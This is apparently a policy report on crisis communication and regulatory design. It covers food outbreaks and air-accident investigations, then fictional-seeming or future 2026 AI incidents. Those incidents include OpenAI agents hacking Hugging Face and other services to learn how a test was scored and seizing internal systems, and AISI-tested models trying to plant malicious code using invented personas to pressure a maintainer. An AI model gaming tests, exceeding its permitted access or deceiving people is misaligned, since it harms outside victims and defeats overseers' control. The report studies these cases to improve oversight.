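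### Canada's listeriosis outbreak, 2008

In August 2008 meat products from Maple Leaf Foods caused an outbreak of the bacterial infection listeriosis that eventually killed 22 Canadians. The agriculture minister, Gerry Ritz, led daily public briefings at first. The following January the government appointed Sheila Weatherill to investigate, and she submitted her report to the agriculture minister on 20 July 2009, according to Weatherill (2012).

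The independent investigator of Canada's listeriosis outbreak found that senior executives in all the key organisations took close to three weeks to become fully engaged (Food in Canada, *Independent investigator releases listeriosis report*). She concluded that the government's message was inconsistent and that a health expert should have delivered it (The Western Producer, 2009). Her 57 recommendations included a greater role for the chief public health officer in future outbreaks (The Western Producer, *Listeria crisis good example of bad communication*).

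The public heard an inconsistent message even though there was one prominent speaker. A minister relies on his officials for what he says, and for much of August the organisations supporting Ritz were not working together. His department also promotes farming, so some viewers had reason to doubt him when he discussed the safety of meat.

A health expert would probably have been a more credible spokesperson but might have known less about the factory. Canada's food inspectors worked for an agency that then answered to the agriculture minister, while the chief public health officer worked under the health minister. He could describe the illness with authority, but he would have depended on another minister's inspectors for information about the factory. Weatherill's recommendation therefore needed a second part requiring the inspection agency to tell him what it found.

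Weatherill's independence was also in dispute. The governing Conservatives had appointed her and she worked in private, so many opposition critics were unlikely to accept her report as final. A permanent investigator would have avoided some of this dispute, and the case for separating functions favours having one for other reasons too.

### Germany's E. coli outbreak, 2011

Several federal and regional authorities in Germany spoke about the same outbreak. Most of the dates up to 30 May come from Food Quality & Safety.

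| Date in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 May | Investigators from the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health body, arrive in Hamburg |
| 26 May | The institute points to cucumbers, tomatoes and lettuce, and Hamburg's government names Spanish cucumbers |
| 30 May | Officials confirm six deaths, and Spain considers action over its farmers' losses |
| Early June | Regional officials name sprouts as a likely cause |
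| 10 June | Federal authorities agree that the cause is sprouts from a farm in northern Germany |
| 5 July | Authorities trace the outbreak to fenugreek seeds imported from Egypt |

Food Safety News (2011) reported that the European disease control agency had counted 4,236 illnesses and 50 deaths by July. The agency's head, Marc Sprenger, told European health officials that the most obvious lesson was that "the EU is still vulnerable to epidemics". The Associated Press (2011) reported that federal and regional responsibilities were tangled, that officials communicated badly and that many people thought the case-reporting system was outdated. Germany's health minister, Daniel Bahr, said the authorities must succeed in "speaking with one voice".

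A single national spokesperson might not have spared the Spanish farmers, because that person could also have wrongly blamed their cucumbers after seeing the early test results. Food Safety News reported that testing had found a dangerous type of E. coli on the cucumbers, which later proved not to be the source of the outbreak. It would have helped more if officials had said that the cucumbers carried a dangerous bacterium but that nobody yet knew whether it was the one making people ill.

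Regional officials correctly named sprouts nearly a week before the federal authorities did. Under a strict single-spokesperson rule, people might have gone on eating sprouts for those days. But the public had already heard one wrong answer from a regional government, so some people may have ignored the right one.

The Robert Koch Institute (2011) and the federal bodies for risk assessment and for food safety reached their conclusion together and agreed the text of the federal statement of 10 June. Strong evidence supported it. In one study, investigators compared restaurant diners by the ingredients in their meals. Those who had eaten sprouts were about 14 times as likely to fall ill, and sprouts could explain all 31 cases. A task force also traced all 41 well-documented clusters of illness to sprouts from one company.

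The agencies had done much of the work together. The *Report on the results of the German EHEC Task Force*, from the federal food safety office (BVL), lists members from five states and both federal food bodies. Scientists from the Robert Koch Institute and the European Food Safety Authority also took part, and BVL coordinated the work. Most of the three weeks before the statement were probably spent finding the answer rather than negotiating how to word it.

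Fear of lawsuits can also delay a warning. *EHEC Outbreak 2011*, published by Germany's federal risk assessment institute (BfR), reports that civil courts found in 2015 that the institute's recommendations during the outbreak had been lawful. That should make German officials somewhat more willing to warn people before the evidence is complete.

### Air accidents in the United States

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents but does not regulate airlines or manufacturers, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another, but it does not assign legal blame.

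It cannot do this without the manufacturer, whose engineers understand the aircraft best. Under the rules in NTSB (2022), it can therefore make the manufacturer a "party" to the investigation, on these conditions:

- The company must supply qualified technical staff, preferably people with no direct involvement in the accident. It may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers.
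- It must follow the NTSB's instructions and promptly hand over everything it learns.
- It may share information internally to fix a safety problem, but must tell the lead investigator about a planned fix before making it.
- It may not release investigative information to the public before the NTSB does, unless the lead investigator approves.

The NTSB can suspend or remove a party that breaks the rules, and nobody can appeal its choice of parties. According to an NTSB form, each representative from outside the federal government must sign a statement that includes a promise not to use the investigation to prepare for litigation.

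At the scene, the NTSB team sets up a command post, names the parties to the investigation and holds a progress meeting every evening. Under NTSB (2024) guidance, journalists, lawyers and the parties' communications staff may not attend these meetings. A member of the NTSB's board is its official spokesperson at the site and gives only facts. Later, each party may propose findings and a probable cause, but the NTSB alone decides. The FAA has a right to take part but no vote on the cause, which is sensible because its own rules or inspections may have contributed to the accident.

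In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded similar aircraft. A month later the NTSB reported that bolts meant to hold the panel appeared to be missing. In June a Boeing employee discussed the investigation with journalists, and the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information. In its final report in 2025, the NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing, and also criticised the FAA's supervision.

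This arrangement addresses one of the problems at Three Mile Island, because the company helps to establish the facts but may not present them in its own favour. It also separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding whether aircraft can keep flying. The FAA made that decision in a day, while the NTSB took well over a year to finish its report.

A drawback of restricting the parties is that if the NTSB misunderstands something, the people best able to notice cannot say so in public during the investigation. They can only tell the NTSB, which may not listen. The arrangement also suits aviation because the immediate danger has usually passed by the time investigators arrive, whereas at Three Mile Island the reactor was still in danger when Denton began to speak.

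### Evidence on consistent messages

*Learning from COVID-19* quotes World Health Organization (WHO) advice that people are more likely to believe and act on a message if they hear it from different sources. Nine of the officials interviewed for the study stressed consistency. Interviewees also thought some inconsistency was almost inevitable, because the science changes and policies must suit local needs.

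Experiments give this advice some support. Iles, Gillman and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding responses to different types of conflicting information about cancer prevention*, randomly assigned 1,027 American adults to read one of eight messages about red meat and cancer. In some messages two expert sources contradicted each other, in some both agreed that the evidence was mixed, and in some one source changed its advice. A control group read messages without conflict. Compared with the control group, people trusted scientists less after reading that experts contradicted each other or agreed that the evidence was mixed. The paper did not report a similar fall when one source changed its advice.

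The damage from conflicting messages may spread to other subjects. In an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, described by the University of Minnesota, people who had read conflicting health information became less receptive to later messages, including advice that experts hardly dispute. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes another experiment, with 3,920 participants, in which conflicting stories made people less willing to share health information.

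It is less clear that announcing a consensus changes what people do. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, found that Czechs underestimated how many doctors trusted the vaccines, and that telling them the true figure raised vaccination. But *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found no causal effect on support for vaccination from telling people that 97 per cent of medical scientists considered the vaccines safe. The Czech study seems more relevant to an emergency because it measured vaccinations rather than opinions, though correcting a persistent misunderstanding about doctors is easier than explaining a new danger.

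None of these experiments compared a single spokesperson with several, and most dealt with diet, screening or vaccines, which people can think about for weeks. The experiments are better evidence for coordination between authorities than for silencing all but one. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review in the Public Health Agency of Canada's journal, suggests presenting a united front when agreement is genuine. It also warns that in research on environmental policy, a stronger expert consensus reduced support among people who distrusted scientists, possibly because it looked like collusion.

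### Evidence on admitting uncertainty early

An official who admits what she does not know may look weak at first but lose less trust if the facts change. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested this on 328 British adults in November 2020, before it was widely known how effective the COVID-19 vaccines were (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022).

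Half the participants read an imaginary announcement that a vaccine was 60 per cent effective. The other half read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. After reading these, both groups trusted the official equally. When they then learned that the best research put the figure nearer to 40 per cent, both groups lost trust, but those who had read the confident version lost more. The difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and the gap in willingness to be vaccinated was about the same size.

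Uncertainty did not reduce trust in the official at the start, but it sometimes does. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in Spain of an imaginary flu outbreak, in which people trusted the health ministry less when its message was uncertain, even when the ministry explained that uncertainty is normal.

The effect may also depend on what people already believe. Mendoza and D’Agostino McGowan (2022), in *Randomized controlled trial*, gave 596 people a health recommendation that later changed, and told half of them at the outset that the evidence was uncertain. This warning raised the odds of greater agreement with the final advice by 61 per cent among people first inclined against it. It seemed to lower those odds by 46 per cent among people already inclined to agree, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

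Gretton and Mastroianni write that a vague remark that an estimate is uncertain can cause more distrust than a numerical range. They also cite a Canadian experiment about an invented microbe in tap water, in which experts disagreed about the danger. Trust in the government was slightly higher when it described a potential risk and recommended precautions. An official who does not yet know how dangerous the water is can therefore say so and still tell people to boil it.

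### Sandman's objection to one voice

Sandman, a risk communication consultant, helped write an emergency handbook for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He could not persuade the editors to remove the instruction to "speak with one voice". He argues that when officials disagree, they cannot both follow that instruction and be honest. He counted 33 uses of "consistent" and related words in the handbook, compared with 13 of "honest" and related words.

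He worries most about who has to keep quiet. Disagreement itself alarms people, so those who want to hide it are usually the ones who think the danger is small. If the colleagues they silence turn out to be right, the public will be unprepared. He also thinks that hiding disagreement usually fails, as it did in the car park at Three Mile Island, and that staff who must pretend to agree either leak their disagreement or quit.

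Sandman gives the example of the WHO's estimates of deaths in a future flu pandemic. Most of its officials used a range of 2 million to 7.4 million, based on two mild pandemics. Others preferred a much higher figure based on the 1918 pandemic. Each group presented its number as the right one. He wanted a spokesperson to explain that both estimates were basically guesses and that colleagues argued about which to use.

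During the SARS outbreak of 2003, Singapore's health ministry saw no medical reason to close schools, but parents were worried. The prime minister announced the closure and described how his ministers had argued over it.

Sandman accepts that some disagreements do harm. The worst occur when two officials contradict each other without seeming to know it, especially about what the government has decided. If a city tells residents to boil water for five minutes and the county tells them seven, he suggests that officials talk by telephone and agree to say five to seven.

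The red meat experiment gives defenders of speaking with one voice a fair reply to Sandman. Trust fell even when both experts calmly agreed that the evidence was mixed, so the kind of openness he prefers can also reduce trust. He would answer that people had too much confidence to begin with. However, his evidence comes mostly from cases he selected and from his own consulting, and it cannot show how often his approach would have worked better.

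One of his own examples also supports both sides. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, Maryland's health secretary, Georges Benjamin, openly departed from federal advice on antibiotics and explained why. He later said it was acceptable to disagree, but in 2003 he told Congress that officials needed "a single, consistent voice" to avoid confusion and panic.

Officials could resolve much of the dispute by treating instructions and evidence differently. People need one answer on whether to evacuate, and the body that decides should announce it. People can cope with hearing that two laboratories got different results, and they are likely to find out anyway. A single spokesperson can report that disagreement, but the arrangement becomes dangerous if her job includes stopping the laboratories from explaining their own work. Sandman (2004), in *How to Let Opinion Diversity Show*, recommends briefing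 as many people as possible, including critics, so that those who talk to reporters at least know the facts.

### What the spokesperson is able to find out

A spokesperson who has no authority over the investigators can report only what they choose to tell her. The FDA's proposed Chief Foods Officer would have had this problem in every outbreak. Denton mostly avoided it because he ran the NRC's reactor office and could question its engineers himself. But nobody had made him responsible for collecting radiation readings from outside the plant, and public information about them remained scattered.

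A spokesperson can also stay informed without line authority over the investigators. At an air accident, the lead investigator manages the work at the site even when a board member is there to speak. The board member can still give a full account because both work for the NTSB and every party must promptly hand over what it finds. A spokesperson therefore needs either authority over the investigators or a legal right to their results. Without either, she may learn too late that her statement is out of date.

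Suppose the invented department makes its Administrator for AI Safety the only person who may speak about Calder 3, while the inspectors still work for the Director of Field Operations. On Thursday morning the inspectors break into the replica water plant in nine of their first ten attempts. The Director wants to check the result before passing it on. At noon the Administrator, who has not been told, tells reporters that only the university has managed the attack. By Friday the result has leaked. The water plant managers have lost a day, and they have less reason to believe her next statement, even if the Director has now told her everything.

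## Who spoke about the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, companies and governments had to decide what to say about AI systems that had attacked real third parties. The United States had no lead regulator to speak for it, so the public heard first from a victim and then from the company whose models were responsible.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Hugging Face gave the first public notice on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said that an autonomous AI agent had accessed some internal data and credentials, and that it did not know which model powered the agent. Hugging Face was still checking whether customers' data had been accessed, but it advised users to replace their access tokens. It had also reported the incident to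 law enforcement agencies.

The notice admitted uncertainty and still told people what to do, which is roughly what the research on public warnings recommends.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to start a separate investigation, which found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. The two companies compared their evidence on 20 July and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models on 21 July.

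OpenAI had already briefed the Trump administration, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). A White House official said in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, knew about the incident and was monitoring it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after somebody had notified the FBI.

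A week after OpenAI's statement, an executive at the cloud computing company Modal Labs confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The same day, OpenAI added seven points to its statement, including that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services, which it did not name. OpenAI disclosed more details in early August, but not in a blog post or written report, according to Fortune (2026).

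The fullest accounts came on 26 August. OpenAI published 37 pages, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published 91, according to Fortune (2026). They revised earlier accounts in several ways.

| Subject | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI's security team found the activity itself | The alert came three days after Hugging Face's notice |
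| Earlier warnings | Not mentioned | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue; on 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal software service |
| Scale | A combination of models | About 700 agents joined the attack |
| Motive | To steal the answers to a test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Other victims | Not mentioned | Accounts on several other services |

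OpenAI labelled its first findings preliminary, and it is hard to blame the company for not counting 700 agents in a day. Leaving out the earlier warnings is harder to excuse, because some of its staff already knew about the alert in June and the takeover in July. OpenAI says, however, that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how the agents were communicating. Readers of the first statement could easily have thought the company had caught the problem promptly.

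OpenAI also stood to gain from a reassuring account, because it was seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model. On 28 July it said first that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in hacking Hugging Face. The August report added that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as the next one OpenAI planned to release, had gained administrator access to the company's own systems. OpenAI described it as a distinct model with different training, and the July statement was true as worded. But a regulator deciding whether to approve the release would have wanted to know about the 19 July incident at the same time.

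Some critics saw the announcement as publicity. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". That criticism is partly unfair, because OpenAI had admitted reducing the models' safeguards and needing better monitoring. But Hugging Face, the victim, was not a fully independent check on OpenAI, because its chief executive praised OpenAI in the statement and OpenAI gave his company access to a restricted programme for security teams. Hugging Face did publish its own detailed technical account, which Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) compared favourably with OpenAI's update.

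### An investigation on the company's terms

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms:

- The investigation covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI had chosen.
- It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the way OpenAI had handled its response.
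- OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.
- METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. OpenAI also let them return twice when their first set of data proved inadequate. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, and about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work. They relied heavily on AI agents to read this material, although those agents were often unreliable.

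The investigation was still useful because it corrected OpenAI's explanation of the motive. The motive matters for preventing another attack, since hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are mainly trying to find out how to fool the scoring system.

But it could not tell Congress whether OpenAI's managers should have acted sooner. Only OpenAI's own report dealt with that, and METR did not see the report before publication and did not have the job of checking it. An American air accident investigator can remove a manufacturer from an investigation for breaking the rules, whereas OpenAI could have dismissed the investigators.

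METR acknowledged that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not need to weigh that risk. About a week after OpenAI's first statement, and well before publishing its own findings, METR had urged companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder.

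### California's lawsuit

A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

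IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI had told his office it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These were incidents OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. However, in a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Someone who read only that statement could think 79 other companies had been attacked.

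A prosecutor has as much reason to stress the worst facts as a company has to stress the best ones. Bonta also argues that nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not been transparent. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. A trial might settle some of this by forcing witnesses to answer under oath, but it could take years. In the meantime, OpenAI's lawyers will probably want to check anything its engineers plan to say in public.

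### The British test

In the second case, a government body, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran the test. During a hacking exercise in late July, some of the AI agents it was testing began acting against real people and organisations. Staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

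AISI accepted some of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. Some instructions had also wrongly implied that the agents could not solve the exercise without breaking its limits. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI also planned an outside review by METR.

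This was a better first account than OpenAI's, mainly because AISI listed its own mistakes at the start. But AISI was both a witness and a party to the incident. To protect its reputation, it could have stressed the model's deceit and left out the faulty instructions, and few outsiders could have noticed. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the failure common to AISI's test and the companies' incidents was that nobody was monitoring them.

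Anthropic, by contrast, was tempted to blame the test. In its first statement, it said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It promised its own investigation. In September, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which misconfigured tests had connected Claude models to the internet, but left the British incident for later.

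Both organisations published again in October, and both paid more attention to the model. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI reported that it had replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, which did not make the model attack less often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It took more than two months, but the public then had two accounts from organisations with different interests, which was more than it had on the motive at Hugging Face before METR's report.

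### What the US government said

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, was the American body best placed to explain such incidents. But in June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over the evaluations. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving CAISI's power.

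The order covered assessments of models, so it might not have prevented CAISI from commenting on a break-in. But CAISI was unlikely to volunteer a comment when the White House had just told it to be quiet.

Security officials sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. On 6 July, for example, OpenAI privately told a software maker about a flaw that its agents had exploited. Announcing the flaw before the maker had fixed it would have helped criminals. But officials can give the same reason for hiding a finding that embarrasses the government or a company it favours, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is the real one.

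The government also said little about its own actions. On 12 June, citing national security, it imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) gave a more specific reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's restrictions later ended through informal negotiations, in what Thomas calls an "improvised approach". Customers who relied on Fable 5 had no published finding they could use to judge whether it was dangerous or when it might return.

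In early August the White House showed companies a framework for reviewing new models but did not let them photograph it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), some companies were relying on memory to follow it, and the final copy had no process for reporting incidents publicly. The White House said it was still working with the industry on how to carry it out.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, civil society groups and critical infrastructure operators, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Trump has named Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as AI czar. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission is among the task force's leaders.

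The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was missing from public discussion of the task force a month later. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that experts worry the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA may be helping privately, but if an AI system attacked a water company, the company's managers could reasonably be unsure whether to call CISA, the FBI or the White House.

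### A protocol for the first hour, day and month

The following protocol is an illustration and does not describe any existing law. Parts of it resemble proposals by Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission*. They want companies to report serious incidents rapidly to the government and affected organisations, and to preserve the evidence. They also want independent evaluators to be free to publish safety findings.

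Suppose Congress has created a lead regulator with an officer on duty at all hours, and a separate investigation board. Time is counted from when a developer, a tester or a victim has good reason to think that an AI system has acted against an outsider without permission, even if the cause is still unknown. "Operator" here means whoever was running the system.

| | First hour | First day | First month |
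|---|---|---|---|
| Who confirms the facts? | The operator or victim tells the duty officer what it knows | The regulator issues a short notice and marks what it has not checked | The board publishes a timeline |
| Who warns those at risk? | The operator contacts every victim it can identify | CISA warns infrastructure operators and software makers, and the regulator advises the public | The regulator updates its advice |
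| Who investigates? | The operator stops the system and saves its records | The board takes over and can demand those records | The board, which chooses its own questions |
| What stays secret? | Everything except warnings to victims | Attack methods, unrepaired flaws, credentials and personal data | Anything that could still help an attacker, with a reason for each deletion |
| Who may overrule a delay? | Nobody may delay a warning to a victim | The regulator may refuse a request to delay the public notice; any delay ends after 72 hours | Only a federal judge may extend a delay |

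If a government body was running the test, the board would issue the first notice in place of the regulator. The operator could publish its own account at any time, as long as it left out the secret material, but it could not edit the board's.

On the first day the regulator would also ask every large developer to check whether its systems were responsible. This might have helped in July, when OpenAI had heard about the break-in by the 17th but asked Hugging Face only about its own data. A question from a regulator that day would have given OpenAI a reason to search its agents' records for Hugging Face's name. If OpenAI had found the connection quickly, it might have stopped the tests before agents gained administrator access to its systems on 19 July.

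The protocol would have helped less with the earlier warnings. Staff did not know of any outside victim when they let the test continue in June, so the reporting clock might not have started. Congress could require a report whenever an agent escapes its test environment, but the regulator would then receive many more reports.

A month is also a tight deadline for the board. METR's report came out 36 days after OpenAI's announcement and covered only part of the incident. A permanent board could probably produce a basic timeline faster because it would not have to negotiate access first. But it should not promise to explain within a month why the agents acted as they did.

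### Objections to the protocol

Companies may look less carefully for incidents if each discovery can be used against them. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own count, and he would have had less to quote if the company had kept none. Congress could prevent the regulator from fining a company solely on the basis of a report it made promptly, while leaving the company liable for what its systems did. Victims could still sue, so some companies would still hesitate to report. The penalties for hiding an incident would have to be heavier than those a company faces after reporting one.

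An early notice may also be wrong. If a regulator had repeated OpenAI's first explanation of the motive, it would have officially backed a mistaken account. It could avoid most such errors by leaving out motives and saying only what had happened, what people should do and what was still unknown. It might still name the wrong company, and if that company's shares fell by a tenth before the correction, a footnote saying that the regulator had not checked would not make up for the loss.

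One company had more than 80 losses of control, so people might start to ignore frequent notices. The regulator could publish immediately only when outsiders needed to act or had suffered serious damage, and list the other incidents once a month. But an official would then decide which incidents were serious, and companies would lobby to keep theirs on the monthly list.

Publishing quickly can also help an intruder. Hugging Face published after it had removed the attacker from the affected systems. A notice on the first day might have prompted a human attacker to hide or do as much damage as possible before losing access. The 72-hour delay is meant for this situation, but a victim that needed a fourth day would have to ask a judge for it.

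Security agencies would have an advantage before that judge, because they would hold most of the evidence about whether publication was dangerous. The president could also dismiss a regulator who refused a delay. The automatic deadline is probably the stronger protection, because anyone who wanted to delay publication past it would have to ask a court.

The British test involved American models and an American software platform. An American regulator and AISI might both have issued notices on the first day, with different facts and advice for the same software volunteers. The two governments could agree that the country where the test took place speaks first, but the American government might not want to wait for the British one if the next target were an American power company.

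## What carries over from other sectors to frontier AI

No country has run a lead AI regulator for long enough to judge the result, so most of the evidence on how to design one comes from food, nuclear power, aviation and finance. The more closely an AI regulator's work would resemble that of regulators in those sectors, the more of this evidence applies.

### Five differences from food safety

| Feature | Food | Frontier AI | Design it favours |
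|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Nearly 275,000 registered facilities | A handful of leading developers | Unified |
| Standards | Often measurable, such as a limit on bacteria | Tests that researchers are still working out | Unified, plus an outside laboratory to repeat important tests |
| Undoing a mistake | A firm can recall a batch | A developer can switch off a model it hosts but cannot retrieve copied weights | Split for releasing weights, unified for withdrawing a hosted model |
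| Publishing findings | Usually safe | May help an attacker | Split |
| Pay | The agency can train its own inspectors | Laboratories pay far more than governments | Unified, but only weakly |

The FDA needs a large field force to cover 275,000 facilities, which was a fair reason for leaving its food inspectors in an office that also covers other products. That reason hardly applies to frontier AI. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American developers, so the head of an AI regulator could know all of them and read every inspection report. But dealing with the same few companies for years would also make regulatory capture more likely.

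A laboratory can tell a food inspector whether a surface carries a dangerous bacterium, but an examiner who fails to make Calder 3 attack a water plant learns only that her own attempts failed. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Examiners will keep changing their tests, and the rules will have to change with them, which is easier if the examiners and the rule-writers have the same chief. Because examiners are unsure of their methods, the government should also pay an outside laboratory to repeat the most important tests.

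A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, faster than most food recalls. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a regulator cannot recall the copies. Mistakenly allowing a developer to publish weights is therefore irreversible, whereas a mistaken refusal delays publication by some months. It makes sense to require approval from two officials who report to different heads before a developer publishes weights that could be dangerous, and to let one official order the withdrawal of a hosted model.

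The FDA can usually name the factory and the bacterium in a contamination case, whereas a full account of the Calder 3 tests would help an attacker. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) also mentions the concern that test results could end up in the training data of later models, which might spoil the tests. But secrecy means fewer outsiders can notice a regulator's mistakes. The outsiders with security clearance who check the lead regulator's work should therefore report to a different chief and review what she withholds, preferably in her offices, so that nobody has to guard a second set of files.

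The difficulty of matching private-sector pay is a weaker argument for a single regulator than it looks, because separate regulators could share a laboratory that pools the few AI PhDs a government manages to hire. Tech Policy Press reported in May 2026 that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

### Why drug companies obey the FDA

In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute attributes much of the FDA's power over drug companies to its control of market entry, which the institute calls a "big stick". A company cannot sell a drug without doctors, and it cannot market the drug to them until the agency approves it. To get approval, the company must show that the drug is safe and works. Once the drug is on sale, the agency relies on monitoring and recalls, and its power drops significantly.

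The FDA's approval process also produces knowledge. Companies run trials and hand over internal documents because they could not sell the drug otherwise, and the FDA reworks the documents for the public. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* says the agency built its own expertise through these reviews. Doctors and insurers are another check because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that the FDA approved too easily.

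In 2024 the institute found no equivalent approval requirement for AI. Cloud services that held federal data needed a security certificate, but a developer could sell a model to everyone else without approval. The largest technology companies could treat fines as a routine business expense. It was also unclear which companies a regulator would cover, because a retailer such as Walmart also develops AI for its own use.

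The US government has since improvised a way to block AI models through export controls. The June 2026 controls kept Anthropic's most advanced models out of use for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That approach has some of the FDA's power to keep products off the market, but the public has learned very little from it because the government has not published its evidence or standards.

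A check required only before a model is sold would also not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. The SAFE AI Act would require the check earlier, before a company's own staff could use a new model.

Control of market entry may matter more than control of the inspectors. The FDA's inspections office covers drugs as well as food, so the officials who review drugs do not command the inspectors either. Drug companies still have a strong reason to cooperate, because their approvals are at stake. Most foods need no approval, so the food programme depends more on inspection. This may help explain why the coalition fought so hard over who commanded the inspectors. An AI regulator that could block a model's release might cope better than the food programme did with having inspectors its policy officials do not command.

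A new agency could not copy all of the FDA's strength, because some of it came from a court practice that no longer exists. For decades, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which discouraged drug companies from suing. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. The AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* advises Congress to give any new AI agency express power to interpret unclear terms. Without that power, if a statute used the term "expert help", Calder could ask a judge to decide what it meant without deferring to the agency.

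The FDA's funding is a poor model because it gives companies influence over their regulator. The same chapter cites an estimate that company fees pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the fees with industry for five years at a time, then reports to the companies on how it used the money and whether it met its deadlines. Congress could charge AI developers a fee without giving them this influence.

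### Approving a product that keeps changing

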